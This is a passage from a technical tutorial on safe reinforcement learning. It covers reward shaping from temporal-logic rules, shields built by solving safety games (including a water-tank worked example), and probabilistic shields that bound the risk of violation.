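|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a house | Always stay in the kitchen | Shielding did well from the start, and shaping soon caught up | The corridor also needed cleaning. Shielding never discovered this, but shaping did |
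| Cleaning near a human | Always keep the human in sight | Shielding did best | The best policy was to stay in the corridor. Shielding kept following the human, and shaping did not |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Keep the cart within the scoring range | Shielding and shaping both did much better than no advice | The stated range was too narrow. Shielding earned less than shaping |
| Reaching a cell in a 6-by-6 grid | Move only down or right | Shielding did best | A wall blocked some of these paths. Shielding fell short of the maximum, and shaping beat no advice |

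When the advice was correct, shielding had an advantage because it also restricted exploration. When all the rubbish appeared near the human, a single random move could make the agent lose sight of the human, which reduced its reward. The learner with the shaped reward and the ordinary learner kept making such moves and never reached the best average reward. In the grid, the computed potential did about as well as a hand-written one based on the distance to the target.

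These experiments measured reward, not how often each agent broke the formula. Nothing bad happened when the robot left the kitchen, and Jiang and colleagues describe the actions outside $W$ as "not recommended", not unsafe. If "stay in the kitchen" had been a real prohibition, the shaped robot that swept the corridor would have failed, and the shielded robot's lower reward would have been a consequence of obeying. The results are good evidence for using shaping when a formula is a hint that may be wrong, but they don't show that shaping makes an agent safe.

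### Ranking several requirements

A real task usually combines prohibitions with a goal and some preferences. In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) rank these as safety, target and comfort requirements. For a car on a race track, the safety requirement is never to hit a wall, the target is to complete a lap, and the five comfort requirements include smooth steering and moderate speed.

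Each requirement $\varphi$ gets a score $r(\varphi,s)$ between 0 and 1. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others can take values in between. The potential multiplies each score by the scores of all more important requirements:

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi} \Big(\prod_{\varphi' \text{ more important than } \varphi} r(\varphi',s)\Big)\, r(\varphi,s).$$

With one requirement of each kind, a car that is safe, halfway to its target and 80% comfortable has a potential of $1 + 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.9$. If it touches a wall, all three terms become zero, so comfort and progress cannot make up for a crash.

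In five simulated driving, landing and walking tasks, agents trained with the hierarchical reward met their safety requirements in 85% to 100% of test episodes. The advantage over other rewards was clearest for a two-legged robot on a course with holes and obstacles. With the hierarchical reward, the robot reached the end safely in 85% of episodes, compared with 29% for a reward designed by experts and 3% for weighted sums of the requirements. With a reward computed from a single temporal-logic formula, it stayed safe in 98% of episodes but never reached the end.

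Berducci and colleagues state that their shaping preserves the best policy, but the set-up they describe does not meet the conditions for this. Episodes end at a violation, at the goal or when time runs out, and the formula does not set the potential to zero at those points. In the race-car task, the potential can be as high as 7 after a comfortable finish and is 0 after a crash, while the task's own reward for finishing is only 1. They also trained with a discount factor of 0.99 but left it out of the shaping term, which in effect adds 1% of the potential to the reward at every step. If the code follows the formulas, the agents' safety may come partly from a hidden penalty for crashing.

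The follow-up work no longer relies on shaping for safety. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) includes the discount factor and restricts the potential to target and comfort requirements. Each safety requirement becomes a cost with its own budget, and the algorithm adopts a new policy only if recorded data show that the expected cost has not risen, at a chosen level of confidence. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai and Vasile, 2021) similarly uses a shaped reward to teach the task to robots with partly unknown dynamics, and a separate filter to correct unsafe actions during training.

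### Shaping with the monitor's states

A monitor already provides a measure of danger, which is how close its current state is to the violating one. Goodall and Belardinelli tested two ways of turning this measure into a potential, using a 15-by-15 grid and a rule with a 22-state monitor. They added the shaping to the cost that trains the backup policy, so a higher potential means a worse state. One version computed a value for each monitor state that rises as a violation gets closer. The other counted the steps needed to return to the monitor's initial state and gave the violating state an infinite value.

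The first version made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a worse policy. The second made learning more stable and led to the best policy. The difference was greater for a Q-learning agent with a fixed penalty weight and no shield. With the first version, this agent learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The second version improved both its safety and its reward.

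Neither change follows from the theorem, because a proper potential would leave the best policy unchanged. In the first version, either learning had not reached the best policy or the set-up broke one of the theorem's conditions. The second version breaks one because no later reward can cancel an infinite potential. That potential acts as an enormous penalty for violations, which may explain the second version's success better than the guidance does.

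Another technique in the same experiment helped without changing the reward. The monitor's transitions are known, so the learner can reuse each observed step as if the monitor had been in any of its other states. From a single step onto a bomb, the agent then learns what that step means under all 22 histories. Without this reuse, both agents learned slowly, and the shielded one had a low probability of staying safe.

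The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the main limitation of shaping rewards from automata is that it requires a formal specification. Anyone who already has a monitor has that specification, and can compare the shaping signal with the formula directly.

### Choosing between shaping and enforcement

Shaping is the right tool when the formula is advice, which the agent should break if doing so earns more reward. For example, the cleaning robot should leave the kitchen when the corridor is dirty. If the agent must follow the formula regardless of reward, the formula is a requirement and needs enforcement. A program that has read a private file, for instance, must not send a message. Shaping can still help such a program learn its task faster, as long as something else blocks the message.

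## Building a shield when the environment's behaviour is known

A shield stops an agent from breaking a rule, however much reward a violation would earn. For a rule such as "no Send after FileRead", the monitor alone is enough because a program can always refrain from sending. With other rules, the agent can run out of safe actions before the violation happens, so blocking only the last step would be too late.

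The bomb rule, which forbids a robot from spending more than two consecutive steps on bombs, already has this problem. Suppose the robot never slips and nine bomb cells form a three-by-three square. The robot steps onto the middle cell of one side and then into the centre. It has not broken the rule yet, because it has spent only two steps on bombs. But its own cell and all four neighbouring cells are bombs, so whatever it does next will break it. A shield therefore has to block the step into the centre.

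*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. If the car moves four cells per step and can reduce that speed by only one each step, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells after it starts to brake. If only five cells are left at that point, no action can stop it from going over the edge.

### Treating the environment as an opponent

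To find the last safe moment, the designer needs a model of what the environment can do. The model has finitely many states and lists, for each state and action, which states can come next. It needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, where the model can ignore the temperature and the drone's destination. The model must include everything that can happen in reality, but it may also include things that never do.

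The construction combines this model with the monitor, as in the product process but without the probabilities. Each combined state $g$ consists of a monitor state and a model state. Let $\mathrm{Post}(g,a)$ be the set of combined states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in $g$. The agent and the environment play a safety game. In each turn, the agent picks an action $a$, and the environment picks any state in $\mathrm{Post}(g,a)$. The environment wins if the game ever reaches a violating state, and otherwise the agent wins. A strategy that keeps a drone safe when the wind always picks the worst outcome also keeps it safe in ordinary wind.

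The following algorithm solves the game:

1. Let $B_0$ be the set of violating states.
2. Add every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome in the current set:
$$B_{i+1} = B_i \cup \{\, g : \mathrm{Post}(g,a) \cap B_i \neq \varnothing \ \text{ for every action } a \,\}.$$
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states outside the final set form the winning region $W$.
4. In each state $g$ of $W$, allow exactly the actions $a$ for which $\mathrm{Post}(g,a) \subseteq W$.

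The set $B_i$ contains the states from which the environment can force a violation within $i$ steps. The algorithm stops because there are finitely many states, and its running time is proportional to the size of the game. In the drone example, a southwest wind can push the drone diagonally. From one cell next to a building, flying north and flying east can both end in a crash, so the first round adds this cell to the lost states. The second and third rounds add cells from which the wind can force a crash within two and three steps, respectively.

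Sometimes the winning region is empty. On the slippery grid described earlier, a slip can turn any action into any other, so the opponent can push the robot towards the water at every step. Every cell from which the robot could reach water is then outside the winning region, even though a long series of slips is very unlikely. In such cases, the designer has to accept a small probability of violation.

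### The water tank

The main worked example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. It flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and not at all while it is closed. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent must learn. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to minimise energy use.

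The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the rule has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big) \\
\wedge\; & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big).
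\end{aligned}
$$

The first two parts are invariants. The other two need memory, because whether the valve may change depends on how long it has kept its current setting. The monitor uses six states to track this, one for each combination of setting (open or closed) and duration (one step, two steps, or three or more).

The model has 100 states, one for each litre of water level from 0 to 99. In each step, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 litre if it is closed. Combining the six monitor states with the 100 levels gives 600 states. Two more states, for "the agent has broken the rule" and "the environment has done something that the model rules out", bring the total to 602. The second counts as a win for the agent, since the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

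Solving the game in whole litres gives these limits:

| Valve so far | Levels in the winning region | Opening, or staying open | Closing, or staying closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 or more steps | 1–99 | allowed up to 93 | allowed from 2 |
| Open for 1 step | 1–95 | allowed | blocked |
| Open for 2 steps | 1–97 | allowed | blocked |
| Open for 3 or more steps | 1–99 | allowed up to 97 | allowed from 4 |
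| Closed for 1 step | 3–99 | blocked | allowed |
| Closed for 2 steps | 2–99 | blocked | allowed |

The valve may not be opened when the level is above 93, because once open it must stay open for three seconds. If the inflow is 2 litres per second and nobody draws any water, the tank gains 6 litres in that time. A tank that starts at 93 reaches 99, which is still allowed, but one that starts at 94 reaches 100 and overflows. If the shield blocked only the last step before an overflow, the valve could open at 94 and the tank could be at 98 two seconds later. Leaving the valve open might then make the tank overflow, and closing it would break the three-second rule.

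The lower limit works the same way. If the valve closes at level 3, it must stay closed for three steps, and the level may fall to 2, 1 and then 0. If it closes at level 4, the level is still at least 1 when the valve can open again. Once it opens, at least 1 litre per second flows in and at most 1 litre per second flows out, so the level cannot fall further. The shield blocks closing the valve at level 3 because the tank could empty under the model, even though it might not if people draw less water.

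The algorithm finds these limits in two rounds. The first removes states in which the next step can break the rule whatever the agent does, such as level 1 with the valve closed for two steps. The second removes states that can lead to one of those, such as level 2 with the valve closed for one step. A third round removes nothing.

### Why the shield is safe and blocks no more than it must

Suppose the run starts in the winning region $W$ and the environment fits the model. Every state in $W$ has at least one allowed action, because the algorithm removed every state without one. Every allowed action leads to another state in $W$, whatever the environment does. By induction, the run stays in $W$ forever and never gets stuck. Since $W$ contains no violating states, the agent never breaks the rule. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it applies to untrained agents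 as well as trained ones.

The shield also interferes as little as possible. Suppose it blocks action $a$ in state $g$. Then the model allows some outcome of $a$ outside $W$, from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* constructs an MDP that is consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, and that gives every outcome the model allows a positive probability. In this MDP, taking $a$ leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. Any shield that guarantees safety in every environment that fits the model must therefore block $a$.

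Each game therefore has a single most permissive shield. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes it as the union of all safe shields, since it allows an action whenever at least one safe shield does.

However, a shield may block safe actions if its model allows for worse behaviour than the environment can produce. If the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, closing the valve at level 3 leaves at least 1.5 litres after three seconds, which is harmless. The shield still blocks this action because its model allows an outflow of a full litre per second. A tighter model would give the agent more freedom, but someone would have to justify the tighter limits, and tracking half litres would double the number of states.

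### Acting before or after the agent chooses

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which is called pre-shielding or preemptive shielding. Alternatively, it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice, which is called post-shielding or post-posed shielding. Both use the same winning region and give the same guarantee, but they affect learning differently.

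With pre-shielding, the learning algorithm has to accept a list that changes from state to state. Several common algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-learning, have versions that do. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how these versions work. A policy that outputs probabilities sets those of the blocked actions to zero and rescales the rest:

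$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \text{ allowed}} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for allowed } a.$$

An algorithm that estimates the value of each action considers only allowed actions, both when it acts and when it estimates the value of the next state.

Suppose the robot's policy chooses "left" with probability 0.5, "up" with 0.3 and "stay" with 0.2, and "left" is unsafe. Pre-shielding changes the probabilities to 0.6 for "up" and 0.4 for "stay", which keeps the ratio between them. A post-shield that replaces every unsafe action with "stay" leaves "up" at 0.3 and raises "stay" to 0.7. The robot then stays most of the time, although its policy gives "up" a higher probability than "stay", and it explores less.

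Post-shielding is easier to add because it works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. The agent needs no information about the shield. To reduce the shield's effect on exploration, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then executes the first safe one, and chooses an action itself only if none on the list is safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest other ways to choose the substitute action, such as a fixed braking action or the safe action that the agent currently values most.

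### What the agent should learn from a rejected action

With post-shielding, the agent proposes one action and the environment responds to another. The agent can treat the executed action as usual, since it has seen that action's reward and next state. It is less clear what it should learn about the action it proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* considers two answers:

- **Give the rejected action a penalty.** The agent learns to avoid unsafe actions without ever carrying one out.
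- **Give the rejected action the substitute's reward.** The agent learns what really happens when it proposes that action while the shield is on.

Removing the shield after training may be unsafe, whether or not the agent was penalised for choosing unsafe actions. Suppose there is water to the robot's left, and the shield replaces "left" with "up", which is the best move. If both actions receive the same reward, the robot learns that they are equally good and may settle on "left". Without the shield, it would then drive into the water. A penalty makes this less likely but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. For example, the agent may have rarely visited some states, or its neural network may generalise badly.

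Pre-shielding has the same limitation for a different reason. The agent has never tried the blocked actions, so it has no experience to show that they are bad.

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of updating the agent after a rejection:

| Method | Update for the proposed action | Update for the executed action |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Substitute's reward | None |
| Penalty | Substitute's reward minus a penalty | None |
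| Safe action | None | Its actual reward |
| Both | Substitute's reward minus a penalty | Its actual reward |

In one experiment, five learning algorithms were trained, with ten random seeds each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. On average, the penalty method needed the fewest corrections and earned the most reward, even compared with the unshielded agents. Updating on the executed action lowered performance when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. This may be partly because some of the algorithms assume that every action they learn from came from their own policy.

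An experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* suggests the opposite. A robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. The learning robot ranked either one or three actions at each step, and was trained with or without penalties for rejected actions. Only the version with three ranked actions and no penalty found the best path. In the long run, penalties should make no difference to this kind of learner, because it values each state by the best action available there, which is never one that only earns a penalty. The 100 training episodes may have been too few. The best method therefore seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. With the shield on, the choice affects how well the agent learns but not whether it is safe.

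### When learning still converges

Algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge with a shield if the agent's input includes or determines the shield's state. With post-shielding, the shield must also choose substitute actions by a fixed rule. The rule may be random and may depend on the environment, the shield's state and the agent's ranking, but its probabilities must not change over time.

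The second condition excludes a shield that picks the safe action with the highest current value estimate, because those estimates change during training. Learning may still work well with such a shield, but this proof does not cover it. The proof also does not help with algorithms that lack a convergence guarantee even without a shield, including most that use neural networks.

Even when both conditions hold, the agent converges to the best policy the shield permits. If a coarse model makes the shield block a harmless action that earns a lot of reward, more training will not recover that reward.

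### The first experiments

The two versions of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* report experiments on six tasks. The shields were quick to build on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Rule | Time to build the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid | Do not hit walls or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | No violations, faster learning |
| 15-by-9 grid | Do not hit walls or the other robot | 0.6 seconds | No violations, best path found by one version |
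| Driving around a block | Do not hit walls | 2 seconds | No crashes, faster learning |
| Water tank | The four-part formula | Under 1 second | Same final policy quality, reached much sooner |
| Pacman-like maze | Do not touch the ghost | Under 7 seconds | Maze cleared from the first episode |
| Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface without divers while oxygen is plentiful | Not given | No violations, no change in score |

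The experiment on the nine-by-nine grid compared a shield with penalties. The robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order, and it learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of value estimates for every state and action. Two robots had no shield, one with an ordinary penalty for violations and the other with a large one. The third had a post-shield, ranked three actions per step and received penalties for rejected ones. Over 100 episodes, only the two robots without a shield had negative rewards. The robot with the large penalty didn't learn faster because of it, and never reached the maximum reward that the other two reached. The shielded robot learned faster, partly because each rejection let it update up to four actions at once.

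This fits the earlier analysis of large penalties, but the experiment tested only one penalty, and the paper does not give its size. The shield also had an exact model of the grid, while the other robots had to discover the walls by hitting them, so part of its advantage comes from better information.

The driving task shows how little of the environment a shield may need to track. A car on a 480-by-480-pixel map moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step, so its tightest full circle took 48 steps and had a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield tracked only which sides of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away, which was enough to detect a wall well before the car's last chance to turn. The learner was a neural network that received the car's position and heading. Without a shield, its reward improved over 150 episodes, but the car was still crashing at the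 end. With the shield and no penalties for rejected actions, the car never crashed.

In Seaquest, the shield corrected the actions of a neural network that had no information about it. The network's score over 100 episodes was about the same with the shield as without it. So a shield does not always speed up learning, though it did in the other tasks. It probably helps most when avoiding violations is a large part of what the agent has to learn.

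Two later experiments support this explanation. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone might try to collide with it. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but only after many collisions and much more training. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent learned this quickly, while the unshielded one never learned to reliably avoid the opponent. Each result is an average over five training runs.

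### Size limits, tools and uses in 2025 and 2026

The main obstacle to exact shields is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of a line of ten cars, where each car must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car in front. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second. If distance is divided into steps of 1 metre and speed into steps of 2 metres per second, two cars have about 50,000 combined states. All ten have more than $10^{32}$, which is far too many to list.

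Their solution is to build a separate shield for each car, which tracks only that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Separate shields are not enough on their own, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can no longer control its own gap. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not cause a crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. The argument is not circular, because the last car has no car behind it and doesn't need the assumption. In their case studies, this reduced the time to build the shields from hours to seconds. For agents that see only part of the environment's state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also splits the model into parts, so that computers can work on them in parallel.

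Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more. Tempest, the only available tool Pranger and Könighofer know of that builds shields for probabilistic environments, can handle only small state spaces because it stores every state individually.

Until recently, researchers had to read Tempest's output into their own training code by hand, but Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy now connects it to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement-learning environments. TempestPy supports both pre-shielding and post-shielding. The user still has to write the model in a specialised language and supply a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. For grid worlds, their companion library MiniGridSafe generates the model automatically. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add similar translations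 for robot simulators.

Shields are still used mostly in games and simulations. Könighofer and colleagues describe recent work on robotics and autonomous driving as first steps towards real-world problems, and *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the shielding of real autonomous systems to future work. Of the 47 papers Krasowski and colleagues found on reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, only a few included physical experiments. The experiments on robot arms and a small race car used methods for continuous motion instead of solving a finite game.

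## Shields that allow a small probability of violation

A strict shield, which allows no risk, leaves the agent with almost nothing to do if every useful action carries a tiny risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a five-by-three grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, the agent falls into the pit with probability 0.125, so it needs no correction under a limit of 0.2, but a strict shield still rejects 98% of its choices.

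One remedy is to allow actions whose risk is low enough, but this is difficult because small risks add up over a run.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

Write $v(s)$ for the lowest probability of violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$, where the state includes the monitor's state. The risk of an action is the probability of violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible:

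$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The δ-shield, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compares this risk with that of the safest available action. It allows $a$ in $s$ if

$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le \min_{a'} r(s,a').$$

A δ-shield with $\delta = 1$ allows only the safest actions, one with $\delta = 0.5$ allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and one with $\delta = 0$ allows every action. The limit is relative to the lowest available risk because a fixed limit would block every action in states where all of them are dangerous. A δ-shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action to take. In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues found that shielded agents violated the safety rule less often and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

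If the safest action has no risk, however, a δ-shield with any positive $\delta$ blocks every risky action, just as a strict shield would. Other designs use a fixed limit on risk instead. The tool by Pranger and Könighofer allows every action whose risk is at most a chosen threshold. If there are none, it allows the least risky ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threshold but calculates the risk over a fixed number of future steps.

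### How the total risk exceeds the limit

Suppose a robot has to cross a wet ledge to reach its dock, and falls into the water there with probability 0.1. On the way it can take two shortcuts, each with its own 0.1 probability of a fall. The limit for the whole run is 0.2. (The probabilities are those of an example by Heck and colleagues.)

At the first shortcut, the safest action has a risk of 0.1, which comes from the ledge. The shortcut has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, which a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows. The risks are the same at the second shortcut, so the shield allows that one too. A robot that takes both falls with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, which is over the limit. With ten such shortcuts, the probability would be 0.69, and the shield would still allow each one.

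A fixed threshold of 0.2 has the same flaw, since each shortcut's risk is 0.19. Neither shield accounts for the risk the robot has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield makes this simplification, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in their MiniGridSafe library. An agent had to reach a goal along a cliff with lava below, on tiles where it slipped north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. The shields kept both agents at a distance from the lava, and both earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent ended with a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Pranger and Könighofer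 plot the violation counts without giving the numbers, and describe the shielded agents' counts only as small.

They also write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, which is true for the risk of each action but not for the risk over a whole run. In the worst case, an agent that takes 50 actions, each with a 0.01 chance of immediate violation, breaks the rule in 39% of runs. With a threshold of 0.001, the figure is 5%. The experiment shows that such shields can work well in practice, but not that an agent's total risk stays below the threshold.

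### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Keeping a record of past risk solves the problem of the two shortcuts. It does not solve the general problem, as Heck and colleagues proved in 2026. They define a shield as a function that receives the history of the run and the agent's current choice, and returns the choice to execute. The choice may be a probability distribution over actions. They consider two guarantees:

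- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy stays within the limit.
- **Maximal permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Strict shields provide both when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield can provide both.

To see why, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a fair coin decides whether the robot enters the left or the right room. Each room offers a safe action and a risky one, and the risky one is certain to break the rule. Consider three policies:

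| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | risky | safe | 0.5 |
| B | safe | risky | 0.5 |
| C | risky | risky | 1 |

Policies A and B are both within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must allow the risky action in the left room for A and in the right room for B. But then it never interferes with policy C, which always breaks the rule. In the left room, policies A and C have the same history and make the same choice, so the shield cannot distinguish them. They differ only in what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

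The same argument works for other limits. For a limit of 0.1, the example can be changed so that only one run in five reaches the coin flip and the others end safely. With a limit of zero, however, the conflict disappears, because policies A and B are also unsafe and the shield can block the risky action in both rooms.

A probability limit is hard for a shield to enforce because the limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, while the shield observes only one. Its decisions therefore depend on assumptions about the other runs.

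### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in every branch it did not enter. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken along the current run, and allows a choice as long as the total fits within the limit:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(r(s_k,d_k) - v(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \varepsilon - v(s_0).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit, $d_k$ is the agent's choice at step $k$, and $h_k$ is the history up to that step. If $d_k$ is a distribution, $r(s_k,d_k)$ is its average risk. The factor $\Pr(h_k)$ is there because a risk taken in a branch that occurs half the time adds only half as much to the overall probability of violation.

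For the robot with two shortcuts, the right-hand side is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. The first shortcut adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$ and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. After the coin flip, however, the risky action adds $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ in either room, which is exactly the limit. The optimistic shield allows it in both rooms and therefore allows policy C. It never blocks a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices observed so far are consistent with some safe policy.

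The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as dangerously as possible in all other branches. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst policy, and allows risky choices only once this total is large enough. In the shortcut example, it blocks the first shortcut but allows the second, because the robot has by then avoided one risk. After the coin flip, it blocks the risky action in both rooms. The probability of violation always stays within the limit, but the shield also blocks policies A and B, which are safe. Heck and colleagues compare this shield to treating a policy as guilty until proven innocent, and the other shield to treating it as innocent until proven guilty.

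### Saturated shields

A safe shield can do better than the pessimistic one if it is fixed in advance where the shield allows risk. After the coin flip, it could allow the risky action in the left room only, or in the right room only. It could also allow the risky action with probability up to $p$ in the left room and up to $1-p$ in the right, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. The probability of violation is then at most $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$.

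Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is safe and allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. They prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, and none is best for every agent, because each allows safe policies that others block.

They build towards a saturated shield step by step:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a history and a choice from a record of the agent's behaviour, and provisionally allow that choice after that history.
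3. Calculate the highest probability of violation among all the policies that the shield would now allow. Keep the addition if this is within the limit, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with the next recorded choice.

The shield's decisions depend on the order of the choices. If the risky choice in the left room comes first, it uses up the whole allowance, and the shield rejects the risky choice in the right room.

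The record can come from old log files or from the shielded agent itself. In the second case, the shield starts out strict, blocks a new risky choice the first time it appears, and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. If the shield approved new choices immediately, it would approve the risky action in whichever room a run reached, left or right. Each approval would look acceptable on its own, but together they would allow policy C.

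### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery grid, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management task in which a device has to serve requests before its battery runs out. They used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a cautious agent and an agent that acts at random. The table shows the greedy agent's results. Each cell gives the probability of violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

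| Shield | Small drone grid, limit 0.05 | Power management, limit 0.05 | Large drone grid, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 0.479 | 0.912 |
| Strict | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 77% | 0.000, 16% |
| δ-shield with a fixed allowance | 0.001, 21% | 0.479, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | 0.234, 81% | 0.161, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000, 21% | 0.000, 77% | 0.000, 16% |
| Built from logs | 0.050, 26% | 0.050, 85% | 0.200, 74% |
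| Updated between episodes | 0.049, 25% | 0.047, 84% | 0.197, 73% |

The δ-shield with a fixed allowance often behaved like a strict shield or like no shield. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, agent and limit. When it stayed within the limit, it sometimes allowed more than the constructed shields, as on the large drone grid.

The optimistic shield did no better. On the slippery grid with the random agent and a limit of 0.05, the probability of violation was 0.73. Judging by the formula, this is probably because chance and the agent's own randomness create many possible histories, each very unlikely, so the weighted total hardly grows along any single run. For the same reason, there is rarely enough caution in one run to satisfy the pessimistic shield, which was about as restrictive as the strict one.

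In the table, the agent's risk in the power-management task appears to fall from 0.479 to 0.161 with the optimistic shield, even though the shield blocked practically nothing. The lower figure probably leaves out later violations, because Heck and colleagues estimated the optimistic shield's results from simulated episodes of 50 steps, whereas they calculated most of the other results exactly.

The constructed shields met every limit and, in most cases, allowed more than the strict shield. The version built from logs had an advantage because its million recorded steps came from the same agent that Heck and colleagues then tested, but the version that started without data did almost as well. Neither helped the random agent on the small drone grid, probably because its histories rarely repeat. A variant that approves choices based only on the current state did better there, but allowed much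 less in many other cases. All the shields were fast enough, with the slowest handling about 700 decisions per second.

### Letting the agent allocate the risk

The shields so far have to guess what the agent would do in other branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent declare it. Their method, known as ProbShield, adds a number $q$ to each state, which is the highest probability of violation still allowed from there. At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit. At each step the agent chooses an action $a$ and also a new level $q'(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

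$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s') \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition means that the average of the levels may not exceed the current level. In the second, $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk $v(s')$, so the agent cannot set a level below that risk. If the agent randomises between actions, the average in the first condition is also taken over its actions.

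In the coin-flip example, the agent must allocate the limit of 0.5 before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits policy A, or the reverse, which permits policy B. It cannot assign 1 to both, because the average would be 1.

The robot with two shortcuts also has to choose. If it takes the first, the water gets a level of 1 because entering it breaks the rule. The level for staying dry can then be at most $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.111$. The second shortcut requires a level of 0.19, so the robot can take it with a probability of at most about 12%. If the robot skips the first shortcut, it keeps its level of 0.2 and can take the second.

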